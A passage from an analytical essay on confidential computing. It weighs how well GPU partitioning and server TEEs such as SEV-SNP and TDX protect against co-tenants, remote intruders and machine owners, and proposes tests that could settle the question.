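An ordinary virtual machine already provides most of the protection against another tenant, but sharing a GPU weakens it. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU among several customers, and *PAGE404* (2026) reports two side channels that cross those partitions on the GH200, which combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU. The channels arise because the partitions share access counters and a driver, so one tenant's activity can have effects that another tenant can see. Giving each tenant a whole GPU avoids this sharing between partitions but may not remove every channel. *A Footprint-Sensitive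 Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns leaks between separate GPUs.

A TEE makes the largest difference against a remote intruder, the adversary that vendors design for, because an intruder who controls the hypervisor must still find a flaw in the TEE. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of such flaws in SEV-SNP and four in TDX. Vendors can usually repair these flaws with updates.

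*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. The attack broke the assumptions that only approved code runs on the chip's security processor and that this code can't read the secret from the chip's fuses. It is harder to repair because an update can't change what is already in the fuses. A machine could therefore prove that it has the latest firmware and, as the title suggests, still be insecure. The attacker never touches the machine, so the usual reply about physical access doesn't apply.

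Current server TEEs make it harder for a machine's owner to spy and leave fewer people able to do it, but they don't prevent it. A company that rents from a large cloud provider may find that acceptable, since a provider caught attaching devices to its customers' servers would lose a great deal of business. The same company should be much more careful with a network that lets anyone join by presenting a valid quote. Chuang and colleagues found many such networks among blockchain projects, where the machine's owner may be an anonymous stranger with money to gain.

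### What would settle the dispute

A decisive test of whether hardware can protect against the machine's owner would need new hardware. A manufacturer could build a server processor that changes the ciphertext on every write and detects altered or replayed data across a terabyte of memory. Independent teams would then get machines to keep and could attach any equipment to them. If they couldn't copy an attestation key after a serious effort, the claim that hardware can replace trust in the operator would be much more credible. If the cheap attacks still worked, vendors would have to advertise protection from intruders only.

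A cloud provider could test the operators' claim on existing hardware by paying a team to fit an interposer to a named server in a working data centre, with one employee's help, and publishing the result. If the team succeeded, that would show that the guards don't supply the missing protection. Failure would prove less, for Anderson's reason, and wouldn't reassure a customer who fears the provider's management.

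The case of the remote intruder depends mostly on access to information. NVIDIA could let outside researchers inspect the CUDA components and firmware that Gu and colleagues could not examine, and explain what the 1,042 registers do. Services that verify quotes could also record which CPU's key backs each quote and check whether the same key appears in two places at once. Valid signatures don't show how many stolen attestation keys are already in use, but such records might reveal some of them.
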